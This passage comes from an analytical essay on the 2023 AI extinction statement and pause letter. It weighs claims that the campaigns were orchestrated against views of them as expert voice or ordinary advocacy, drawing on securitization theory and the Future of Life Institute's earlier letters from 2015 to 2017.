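Most of these critics believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the fullest case for this in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the extinction statement came out. They wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories think current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories think runaway AI still requires an unforeseeable scientific advance, as Lazar and colleagues supposed most of them did, then inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power should come first. They added that a "rogue human" with AI's help would become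 dangerous long before a rogue AI did.

This dilemma is weaker than it looks. Someone might believe that the danger is ten years away and that preparing for it will take ten years, which would make it urgent even though no existing system is lethal. Häggström points out that by 2024, estimates of the time until transformative AI might arrive had shrunk from decades to, in many cases, single-digit years. But Lazar and colleagues have good reason to ask the executives who signed why they carried on.

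Calo supplied a necessary premise of the argument, that "money and attention are finite". He noted that the Center for AI Safety had itself used the word "priority". Two weeks earlier, after Hinton's public warnings, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute had similarly asked people to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June, an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

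The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly answered the editorial a month later in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, particularly when the two are connected. For example, algorithms that addict people to their devices could leave a society less able to handle any other threat. Brauner and Chan likewise argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

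Häggström uses a simple model to show that whether concern about AI safety crowds out concern about AI ethics is an empirical question. If the two fields share a fixed amount of attention, any gain for safety comes at the expense of ethics. But a frightening headline about safety may also increase the total, and if enough of the extra attention reaches ethics, both fields gain. He cites two preliminary studies whose results lean toward both fields gaining.

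Müller and Spielkamp have a stronger argument than the one about scarcity. People who rank problems by multiplying probabilities by future lives will put extinction first however large the budget is, so present harms will never take priority. This objection is sound against anyone who reasons this way, but it does not apply to a signatory who thinks extinction would be terrible for people alive now and has never made that calculation.

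The dispute has also become personal. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction to the pause letter as a sign of an emerging "identity-based conflict" between people concerned about AI's existing effects and people concerned about its future power. Gebru complained to Truthdig that Hinton had called her concerns minuscule compared with his own. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly on this subject by leaving out his statement that bias and discrimination need urgent attention.

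Even if the distraction is real, it would not show that anybody orchestrated it, because a spontaneous, honest warning can also draw news coverage away from other subjects. A well-funded campaign, meanwhile, might fail to distract anyone.

### Coordination and deception

Every open letter requires coordination. Somebody has to write the text, approach possible signatories, keep the list private until a chosen day and tell reporters about it. Showing that the 2023 statements were coordinated in this way does not discredit their warning unless there was also deception, for instance if signatories did not believe what they signed or if the organizers concealed that a donor had dictated the wording.

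The tobacco industry is the usual example of a coordinated campaign. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the scientific findings against them by asking for more evidence. He thinks AI executives have gained the same protection by exaggerating a future danger, whereas the tobacco companies cast doubt on a present one. He doubts that there was a secret meeting in 2023 and thinks it more likely that the executives saw the power of the extinction story and "pushed ahead".

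Kayser-Bril is alleging opportunism, which is easier to believe than a conspiracy but does less to discredit the warning. Kayser-Bril also writes as if the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety wrote it, and the two executives signed it along with hundreds of people who had no AI company to protect. Even if the executives signed out of opportunism, that would be little evidence of why the others did.

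A case between honest coordination and deception may matter more than either. If one donor had paid for the kind of training that Ahmed and colleagues described, and its graduates sincerely believed in the danger when they signed a letter about it, nobody would have lied. Newspaper readers could still get a false impression, because a list of names and affiliations does not show who paid for the signatories' training, and the remedy would be to disclose that funding.

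### Whether it matters who paid

Defenders of the organizations reply that who funds an argument does not settle whether it is true. Price and Connelly describe attacks on the character and motives of people who give warnings as noise, which a good institution filters out "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". They compare the AI debate with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. Their employer's interest in the seals had no bearing on how the seals would behave in the cold. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died.

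Price and Connelly admit that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly had helped design the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the machine that AI researchers fear. They are also not neutral. Connelly directs the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded, and Price used to be its academic director. By their own rule, these ties should count against them only if their credibility is affected, and the *Challenger* story they tell is accurate.

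Critics answer that funding decides which arguments get heard. If a donor pays for staff, conferences and press officers to promote one of ten equally serious warnings about AI, a minister might hear that warning every week and the others twice a year. She would naturally conclude that it is the gravest, even if everything she heard was true. Lazar and colleagues made this complaint about the people missing from the center's "AI power list", many of whom had been describing large-scale harms for years with much less attention. Müller and Spielkamp give the example of a neglected warning that human rights violations could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate, leaving humanity unable to deal with any existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as a rogue AI, but it is harder to model and attracts far less attention from longtermists.

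The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The defenders are right that no grant can change how likely extinction is, but a grant can change how high a minister ranks the risk, as the critics say. The critics' point applies to the center's sentence, which was about priorities. But because it only calls the ranking into question, it gives a minister who accepts it no reason to dismiss the warning she has heard, though she would have reason to look for the other nine.

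## The third view: this was ordinary advocacy aimed at governments

People who hold the third view can accept much of what the critics describe, including the rich donors and the skilled publicity. They see the 2023 statements as petitions to governments, written by people using methods that political scientists had described about 25 years earlier.

### The four tactics of an advocacy network

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the standard account of these methods in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They studied campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women, and concluded that the campaigners formed advocacy networks, whose members share values and a common language and constantly exchange information and services. Members may include charities, journalists, churches, scholars, sympathetic officials and foundations, so Open Philanthropy's presence would be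 normal and not a sign of impropriety. Shared values hold these networks together, whereas Haas's epistemic communities also need recognized expertise and shared tests of evidence.

*A Bloodless War*, an E-IR essay on the campaign to ban landmines, explains that in Keck and Sikkink's model, information is a network's "most valuable currency". Campaigners frame it so that their cause fits goals officials already have. The extinction statement did this briefly. Governments already employed people to work on the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons, and the center asked them to add AI to the same list.

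Keck and Sikkink distinguished four tactics, and the organizations used all of them in 2023. One is information politics, which means producing credible material quickly and getting it to people who can use it. DW reported that the center posted a summary of Yoshua Bengio's recent thinking on how an AI could threaten human existence shortly before publishing its statement. Hendrycks told ABC News that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

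In symbolic politics, campaigners use a familiar event or image to make sense of a remote problem. The Center for AI Safety used nuclear war, announcing the statement under a headline about a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline went further than the statement, which called both dangers priorities but did not say they were equally large.

In leverage politics, a weak group persuades a stronger one to apply pressure for it. The institute had no power to stop OpenAI from training a new model, so it asked governments for a moratorium. Accountability politics means holding powerful people to what they have already said. A few weeks before the letter, OpenAI had written that independent review before training and an agreement to limit the growth of computing power might become important "at some point". The institute quoted the passage and replied that that point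 had come.

The comparison with landmines also shows what the AI campaigners lacked. Keck and Sikkink thought that networks do best when an issue involves bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short causal chain shows who is responsible. Landmines meet both conditions because they injure children and the governments that bought them can be identified. Extinction from AI has no victims yet, and experts dispute every link in the causal chain. The organizations probably relied so heavily on signatures from worried experts because they had no injured people to show the public.

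Calling a campaign ordinary advocacy can imply that it was calculated. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) point out that scholars who admire advocacy groups also describe them as savvy interest groups that make the most of scarce resources. Keck and Sikkink themselves wrote of activists who "seek out resources" and "conduct public relations", though they meant it kindly. Ron and colleagues also mention a survey in which Western Europeans trusted nongovernmental organizations more than private corporations. The company heads who signed the center's statement benefited from that trust, since the same sentence on OpenAI's website would have looked more like advertising. Some people saw it as advertising anyway, including Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.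 Someone who holds the third view could agree with Baker about the executives and still think the nonprofit was engaged in ordinary advocacy.

### Functional actors and Floyd's five roles

Securitization theorists call outsiders who influence security policy "functional actors". In 1998, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined a functional actor as one "who significantly influences decisions in the field of security" without being the threatened object or calling for its protection. They gave some examples but did not develop the idea further. Buzan told Rita Floyd by email in 2018 that they had pulled the term "out of the air".

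In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, Floyd reviews the 1998 examples and finds that nearly all belong in other categories. Armies execute securitization, because they carry out the emergency measures. Arms manufacturers request it from governments, sometimes because they see a real threat and sometimes to sell weapons. Environmental groups also request it, since only states can join a climate treaty with real enforcement powers. Companies that poison a river are threateners. The institute and the center look most like the environmental groups. The AI executives who signed the extinction statement are harder to place, because they resemble both the arms manufacturers and the polluters.

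After this sorting, Floyd is left with people who endorse or oppose a securitization for the sake of others. Many British people, for example, objected to President Trump's border policies, although they were neither the Americans he promised to protect nor the migrants he called a danger. Floyd uses "veto" to mean only "oppose". Most of these people have no formal power to stop a securitization, and the British protesters did not change Trump's policy.

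She divides functional actors into five roles:

- Gatekeepers, chiefly the news media, control which claims the public hears and in what light. Fox News and the *Guardian* covered the same caravan of migrants in 2018 and left their audiences with opposite impressions.
- Legitimaters or delegitimaters, such as parliaments and foreign leaders, make a policy look rightful or wrongful.
- Epistemic communities judge it by evidence and argument. Floyd includes academics, think tanks, nongovernmental organizations and businesses with relevant knowledge.
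- Rebels are ordinary people who object, often by protesting.
- Champions are famous people who lend their prestige to a cause without producing any of the science, as Al Gore did for climate change.

One person or group can play several roles, and the center's list of signatories included people in different ones. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio spoke as experts, the singer Grimes could only be a champion, and Kersti Kaljulaid, as a former president, came close to being a legitimater. Floyd would probably put both organizations among the epistemic communities, though for the statements they mostly gathered and publicized other people's expertise. She also concedes that experts' influence depends on whether people perceive them as objective, and that experts sometimes pass off vested interests as objective knowledge. Critics who think funders orchestrated the alarm make much the same complaint.

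### From asking to endorsing

Floyd separates requesters from functional actors by timing. A requester tries to get a securitization started, and a functional actor endorses or opposes one already under way. Arms manufacturers often do both in turn. She also includes pre-emptors, who try to stop a securitization before it begins. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, who wanted rules for AI but objected to talk of apocalypse, fit this description fairly well in the spring of 2023.

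The idea of a requester draws a good deal on the work of Juha Vuori. His *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (2008) extended securitization theory to undemocratic countries and distinguished several purposes of securitizing speech. A ruler may want to justify something he is about to do. People outside government may only want to raise an issue on the agenda of those who can act, and Vuori thinks they can do so if they have enough "social capital", meaning roughly prestige and connections. He classes such speech as directive, philosophers' term for speech that tries to get the listener to do something, as requests and orders do. Its content takes the form "do X in order to repel threat Y".

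The pause letter fits this formula well. The institute asked for a six-month halt (X) and described several dangers that the halt would help avert (Y). The center's extinction statement was an incomplete request because it named extinction as the danger (Y) but did not ask for any action (X). Officials were therefore free to choose a remedy, including one much milder than some signatories wanted.

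By Floyd's test, the institute was clearly a requester in March 2023. The center's role two months later is less clear. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry 2023) cites a *Guardian* report of 25 May that the British prime minister's office had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time. The center published its one-sentence statement five days later, so the statement cannot have prompted that acknowledgment, although the pause letter or the prime minister's talks with AI executives may have. If a government's words are enough to begin a securitization, the center was already endorsing one in Britain while still requesting one elsewhere.

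By autumn governments had begun to act. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, and the Bletchley summit opened two days later. The two organizations had some access to British officials by then and could comment on measures already taking shape. That would make them functional actors, but only if the measures were security measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their training and test results, and that regulators routinely expect the same of drug companies and aircraft manufacturers. Someone who regards the order as normal regulation would conclude that no securitization had begun. The organizations would then still be requesters, or simply lobbyists on a technical subject. In either case, the institute was still a requester on the moratorium it wanted, since no government had started on one.

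### Speaking for humanity when one belongs to it

Under Floyd's definition, a functional actor must be neither the threatened party nor the source of the threat. But the extinction statement warns of a danger to humanity, so everyone who signed it, including Hendrycks and Bengio, is among the threatened. Taken literally, the definition would leave no functional actors in any debate about human extinction, because everyone would belong to the audience and be speaking on their own behalf.

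Floyd accepts a more limited version of this result. She says scholars who belong to a threatened electorate are part of the audience and can object for themselves. She also admits that the border can be fluid, as when members of a parliament represent the citizens a policy is meant to protect. She adds that the label does not affect anyone's ability to object.

Her example of Al Gore suggests a solution. Gore first requested and later endorsed the securitization of climate change to protect future generations, to which he does not belong. Similarly, a longtermist who signed the extinction statement to protect people not yet born would be a functional actor, while someone who signed it out of concern for their own children's safety would be closer to the audience. This is an odd way to classify signatories, because it depends on private motives that a list of names does not reveal.

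Floyd makes a more useful distinction in one of her notes, where she observes that "on behalf of" can mean either for someone's benefit or as someone's representative. The center and the institute could reasonably claim to act for humanity's benefit, but nobody had chosen them to represent it.

Hobson and Corry explain why that matters in a reply to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed a policy of "existential security" for the whole species. Their criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that humanity is not a neutral category, because people who claimed to defend civilization have often excluded others as savages, and because people contribute to extreme risks, and are exposed to them, very unequally. They fear that a powerful group could pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing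 as humanity".

This objection has little force against the goal of the extinction statement, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but it has more force against particular remedies. A halt to training would impose quite different losses on a start-up in Nairobi, an established company in California and a patient waiting for a new drug. An organization that proposes such a halt in humanity's name is also deciding, without a mandate, whose losses are acceptable.

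### Scientists as the ones who declare the threat

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe scientists and technical experts as securitizing actors, who use their expertise to engage "functional actors such as national governments". This nearly reverses Floyd's model, in which a government that adopts emergency measures is at the center and outside experts try to influence it.

The two researchers applied thirty codes to their twenty-five texts, counted how often each code occurred and checked which ones occurred together. They took frequent talk of adversaries and militarization as a sign of threat-based securitization, and frequent talk of regulation as a sign of the risk-based kind. In Biden's order, regulation accounted for 20.3 percent of the coded passages and militarization for 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the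 president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3.3 percent and militarization for 10.7 percent, and the commissioners referred to China 696 times. The contrast between these two long documents is convincing.

Counting codes is much less informative for a sentence of twenty-two words. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the extinction statement as threat-based macrosecuritization based on their reading of it. They say it presents AI as an existential threat to humanity, calls for urgent action and compares AI with dangers that have justified exceptional measures. The first and third points are fair, but the center asked for the risk to be made a priority and said nothing about urgency.

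The paper also classifies some very similar language as risk-based. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The main difference is that these scientists also recommended research and international governance. The center's sentence may have received the more alarming label mostly because it was short. The paper does not cite the pause letter, which would have been a good test of the scheme.

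Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study, so they have a professional interest in the subject. They conclude that governments should handle AI through conventional policymaking where they can, so this interest does not seem to have pushed them toward alarm.

Whether scientists or governments were the securitizing actors depends on whether one thinks the declaration or the emergency measure matters more. Floyd's scheme seems to fit 2023 better, because each organization needed a government to halt a training run. But her scheme tends to hide the role of outside groups in supplying politicians' words, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells capture. The president of the European Commission, for example, quoted the extinction statement.

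### What each label implies about responsibility and credibility

The label affects who should be held responsible for what governments do next and what a skeptical official should check before believing the warning.

| If the organizations were | Who answers for the measures that follow | What would most damage the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The voice of an epistemic community | Officials, and the experts for the quality of their advice | Signs that the experts lacked relevant knowledge or did not judge independently |
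| Members of an advocacy network | Officials, and the campaigners for the accuracy of their claims | Exaggeration or concealed donors |
| Securitization requesters | Mainly the government that grants the request | Private gain from the measure requested |
| Functional actors | Mainly the government already acting | A stake in the policy they endorse |
| Securitizing actors | The speakers, along with those who carry out the measures | Use of fear to avoid normal scrutiny |

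The heaviest burden falls on a securitizing actor. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) distinguishes what people do in saying something from the effects they produce by saying it. Someone who declares a threat to survival may frighten nobody, but she still tries to change what others are entitled or obliged to do. Vuori therefore holds her responsible for the declaration, and he thinks her words commit her whatever her intentions. If a government one day cited the risk of extinction to justify spying on AI researchers, the center would bear part of the blame on this account, even if it had only wanted a public discussion. That seems harsh on the center, whose one-sentence statement proposed no measures, and more reasonable for the institute, which had proposed a moratorium.

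Requesters also bear some responsibility. In 2018 Floyd weighed the arguments for and against making harmful securitizing requests a crime. Floyd (2024), in *Non-state Actors and the Obligation to Securitize*, argues that groups within a state may go beyond requests and securitize only if the state is failing in its duty to provide security. They may then even have an obligation to do so, unless weightier considerations count against it. Only organized groups can have such a duty, so it could fall on the center or the institute but not on several hundred signatories connected only by a web page.

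Whether governments were failing in this duty in early 2023 depends on how serious the danger was, which was the point in dispute. Having no plan was gross neglect if AI might kill everyone within ten years, but not if the danger was imaginary. Floyd's test cannot settle that disagreement, though it implies that the organizations had less license to act in the state's place once governments began to address the issue.

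Being seen as ordinary advocacy both hurts and helps a campaign's credibility. Officials expect campaigners to choose striking comparisons and sympathetic experts, so they discount what they hear, but they don't need to suspect a plot. The Center for AI Safety avoided some of this discount by putting its signatories' names ahead of its own. But it counted Hendrycks, its executive director, among the AI scientists on its list, so an official could not assume that every expert in that group came from outside the campaign.

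## Whether the 2023 letters were new: the Future of Life Institute's letters from 2015 to 2017

By 2023 the Future of Life Institute had been collecting scientists' signatures for eight years. Critics who believe that funders planned the alarm can cite the earlier letters as the groundwork, while people who think the organizations gave experts a voice can use them as proof that the worry is older than the commercial boom in AI.

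### A private conference and a mild letter

The first letter grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records that the organizers admitted no journalists and barred participants from repeating anyone's remarks without permission. Jaan Tallinn, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) provided money and organizational support. Industry also played a large part. All three founders of DeepMind, which Google already owned, sat on the scientific committee, and Google's general counsel joined a panel on law.

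One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion would happen if a machine became so good at improving itself that it soon far surpassed human ability. Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke, and the program included the question of whether people could contain such a machine.

Almost none of this appeared in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the four-paragraph letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 11 January. The signatories welcomed the steady progress of AI, which they thought might help end disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and attached a longer document with examples. The letter does not mention extinction or regulation, or use the word "risk". The organizers may have been playing down their worst fear, or they may have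 settled on the one request that everyone present could accept.

The organizers had prominent signatories before they made the letter public. It circulated at the conference, according to a participant's note published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015), and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on the day of release. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage by the BBC, CNBC and about a dozen other outlets. By the time *AI Magazine* reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter. Stuart Russell was first on the list of signatories, followed by the president of the main American association of AI researchers. Musk was thirty-seventh and Stephen Hawking forty-sixth.

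Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the January 2015 letter, but so did Yann LeCun, who did not sign the extinction statement eight years later. Ryan Calo, who had given a talk in Puerto Rico, also signed the letter, and he criticized the extinction statement in 2023. Anyone could support the letter while thinking human extinction far-fetched, so a signature is good evidence that a scientist approved of safety research, but not that he or she feared extinction.

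### Musk's ten million dollars

Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the institute on 15 January, four days after the letter came out. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. He was referring to the letter, which he had signed himself after speaking at a conference. According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy.

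The institute invited proposals for the first $6 million and received nearly 300. Open Philanthropy followed the selection closely, decided that good projects would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, who later signed the extinction statement, was one of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy review the first round. Fortune (2015) reported in July that 37 research groups would share about $7 million. A team at Carnegie Mellon University would try to make AI systems explain their decisions, and a Stanford researcher would study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research center and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Conn's (2018) *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and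 Robust* reports that the institute spent another $2 million of Musk's money in 2018 on ten grants, this time for research on artificial general intelligence.

These grants are the best evidence from the period for the charge of orchestration. Open Philanthropy described the program as "early-stage field-building" and as the first attempt to fund mainstream academics to work on the subject. Russell led one of the funded projects. Donors were paying to get more experts to take AI risk seriously, and some of those experts later advised governments or signed warnings.

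The rest of Open Philanthropy's account makes a long-planned campaign seem unlikely. The institute was run entirely by volunteers and handled the grants without a public relations professional. Its staff had overstated the number of very strong proposals, and some good applicants from leading institutions withdrew, which may be one reason deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, was underrepresented. Open Philanthropy is also unlikely to have been preparing the way for a government moratorium, because it listed as a risk that attention to the field might lead to "counterproductive regulation" and expected its grant to make this less likely.

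### A call to ban autonomous weapons

On 28 July, six months after the Future of Life Institute had asked for research, Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The signatories wanted governments to ban offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. They predicted that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades" and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) remarked that this letter was much more forceful than the January one.

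Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) reported that more than 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others signed the letter almost immediately. Demis Hassabis signed with 21 DeepMind colleagues. Journalists wrote mostly about Musk, Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, according to *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that was already pressing for a ban.

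The signatories acted partly out of fear that autonomous weapons would provoke a public backlash and that the world would lose the benefits of civilian AI. They were asking governments to restrict one use of AI so that the rest could go ahead, which is hard to read as the first stage of a plan to stop AI development.

The letter was clearly aimed at the discussions on autonomous weapons that governments were holding in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations (UN) treaty that also covers blinding lasers. Russell had addressed one of the meetings in April 2015, and the governments were due to decide in November whether to continue. In December 2016 they agreed to begin formal talks. Walsh later said that the letter had "helped push this issue up the agenda". This is plausible, but he was its co-organizer, and the discussions began before it.

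### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute brought researchers and executives together again to find out whether they shared a vision for AI. They met at Asilomar in California, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the staff collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles and surveyed the guests before they arrived. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the list and sometimes produced rival versions of the same principle. The staff then polled everyone on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 percent supported.

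Most of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are uncontroversial, such as that AI systems should be safe, that people should control their own data, and that many should share in the benefits. But the document also covers existential risk, which the institute had left out of the research letter. *Asilomar AI Principles* calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact (principle 21) and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves (principle 22). Six years later, the institute's pause letter quoted principle 20, that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth and needs commensurate care.

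The ninety percent agreement was among invited guests, not the whole profession, and some of them had reservations about what they voted for. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed a principle against assuming upper limits on what AI could do, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He called this "a distraction" from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Critics of the extinction statement made the same complaint in 2023.

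Gizmodo soon counted nearly 2,300 endorsements of the principles, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Hassabis, Bengio, Musk and Hawking were among the supporters. In 2018 the California State Senate unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute, and in 2023 a State Assembly committee considered an almost identical one.

### Company founders and a film about drones

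Walsh organized another weapons letter in August 2017, this time for founders of AI and robotics companies. The institute hosted it, and 116 founders from 26 countries signed. Walsh released it at the same annual AI conference, held that year in Melbourne, on the day formal UN talks were due to begin. The UN had cancelled that meeting because several states had not paid their contributions, so the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) urged governments to double their efforts at the talks in November.

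Some of the founders had signed earlier letters. Russell, Hinton and Bengio, who had signed as professors in 2015, now signed for companies they had founded, alongside Musk and Hassabis. Adding up the signatures on the letters would therefore count several people twice, although Walsh's university correctly announced in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017) that AI companies had taken a joint stand for the first time. The announcement was also stronger than the letter. World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) noted that the press release demanded a ban, while the founders had only implored governments to "find a way to protect us all". The Center for AI Safety would later give its extinction statement a headline that was also stronger than the text.

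Ryan Gariepy, the robotics executive who signed first, said that autonomous weapons were a real danger, unlike other possible forms of AI that were still "in the realm of science fiction". He evidently did not see the letter as a warning about superintelligence, and there is no reason to read the other founders' signatures as such a warning.

When the UN talks finally opened on 13 November, the institute had a seven-minute film ready. "Slaughterbots", which it made with Russell, shows a near future in which swarms of cheap armed drones carry out assassinations and terrorist attacks. At the end Russell appears as himself and warns that the technology already exists and that time is short. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) describes how he showed the film in Geneva at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during the talks.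 *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by Russell's research center, CHAI, reported a vast amount of media coverage. In the week before the talks, more than 200 Canadian and 100 Australian scientists had written to their prime ministers in support of a ban.

Governments still have not agreed on a treaty. In November 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that they had given themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. Any single country can block a decision under the convention, and Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Max Tegmark complained that this was the fourteenth year of talk.

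### A repertoire of letters

The sociologist Charles Tilly's *Contentious Performances* develops the idea that people who make demands of the powerful draw on a "repertoire", a limited stock of methods they already know. Petitions, processions and public meetings are common examples. Groups repeat what has worked for them and copy what has worked for others. They tend to choose a familiar method even when a new one might serve them better.

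The institute's campaigns drew on five steps. Its staff gathered influential people in a closed meeting, wrote a short text, got well-known people to sign it before inviting the public to do so, released it to coincide with an event, and took the request to a policymaking body. No campaign between 2015 and 2017 clearly included all five. The research letter and the Asilomar principles came out of the institute's own conferences, while the two weapons letters and the film were released to coincide with conferences held by others. But by the end of 2017 the institute had used every step at least once. The Center for AI Safety, which did not exist then, used several of them in 2023, which is consistent with methods spreading between groups.

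By 2023 the institute had eight years of practice and a long list of past signatories, so it could gather a thousand names quickly. This makes a hidden organizer less necessary to explain the 2023 letters. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak had all signed the institute's first letter, so the public should not have taken the pause letter as a sign that scientists had suddenly become concerned about AI.

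### From a request for research to a request for a halt

The institute's request did change, from more research in January 2015 to a halt by the leading laboratories in March 2023. Someone who suspects a plan might say that the institute began with a request nobody could refuse and raised its demands once it had recruited enough scientists.

The weapons letter suggests a simpler explanation. The institute's demands seem to have depended on how close it believed the danger to be. In July 2015 it was already willing to support a prohibition when it thought a danger was only years away, whereas the program in Puerto Rico still included the question of whether human-level AI would happen at all. GPT-4 would have made the danger from AI look much closer.

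Letters with stronger demands also drew more signatures. The institute's web pages show 11,251 for the research letter and 5,720 for the Asilomar principles, compared with 34,378 for the ban on weapons and nearly as many for the pause. Its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has more than 134,000. An advocacy group would have noticed the difference, although these totals are only a rough guide because the letters were open for different lengths of time.

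The conference program is better evidence of early concern about superintelligence than any of the signatures. Tegmark, Tallinn, Musk and the founders of DeepMind were discussing an intelligence explosion almost eight years before ChatGPT and before OpenAI existed, so executives did not invent the fear in 2023 to sell chatbots. But executives also had a stake in the debate in 2015, because DeepMind's founders were helping to set its agenda while building the technology under discussion.

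## How the two 2023 statements were drafted and signed

According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, whom it did not name. The other signatories had no part in drafting it and learned of the letter only when somebody asked them to sign. By contrast, the guests at Asilomar had rewritten the institute's principles in small groups before endorsing them in 2017.

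Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that Elon Musk had no role in drafting the institute's open letter. Many people had suspected that Musk was behind it because he had signed it and his foundation had given the institute a lot of money. Tegmark had an obvious interest in denying it, but his answer is consistent with the institute's own list of the people it consulted.

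The institute recruited its best-known signatories one at a time. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures and had their signatures weeks before publication. OpenAI released GPT-4, the model named in the letter, only two weeks before the letter became public, so the staff either worked very quickly or began before they knew which model to name.

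### A broken embargo and false names

Although the letter is dated 22 March, the institute kept it under embargo. Someone posted it on social media early, and by Tuesday 28 March it was public and pranksters had begun adding names. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that impostors had signed the early list as Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun.

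The Future of Life Institute removed the false names and stopped displaying new signatures while its staff checked them. It also told Vice that it had "independently verified" every signatory through direct communication, which cannot have been true of the original list. By 31 March it claimed only that the names at the top were genuine. Under the rules it now publishes, everyone who signs must confirm an email address, and a staff member reviews the name after filters have removed spam and duplicates. The institute marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration.

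An early version of the letter also contained a mistake. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted it as asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was not training GPT-5, and the final version omits the phrase. The mistake was in the sentence with the letter's main demand, so a well-drilled campaign would probably have caught it.

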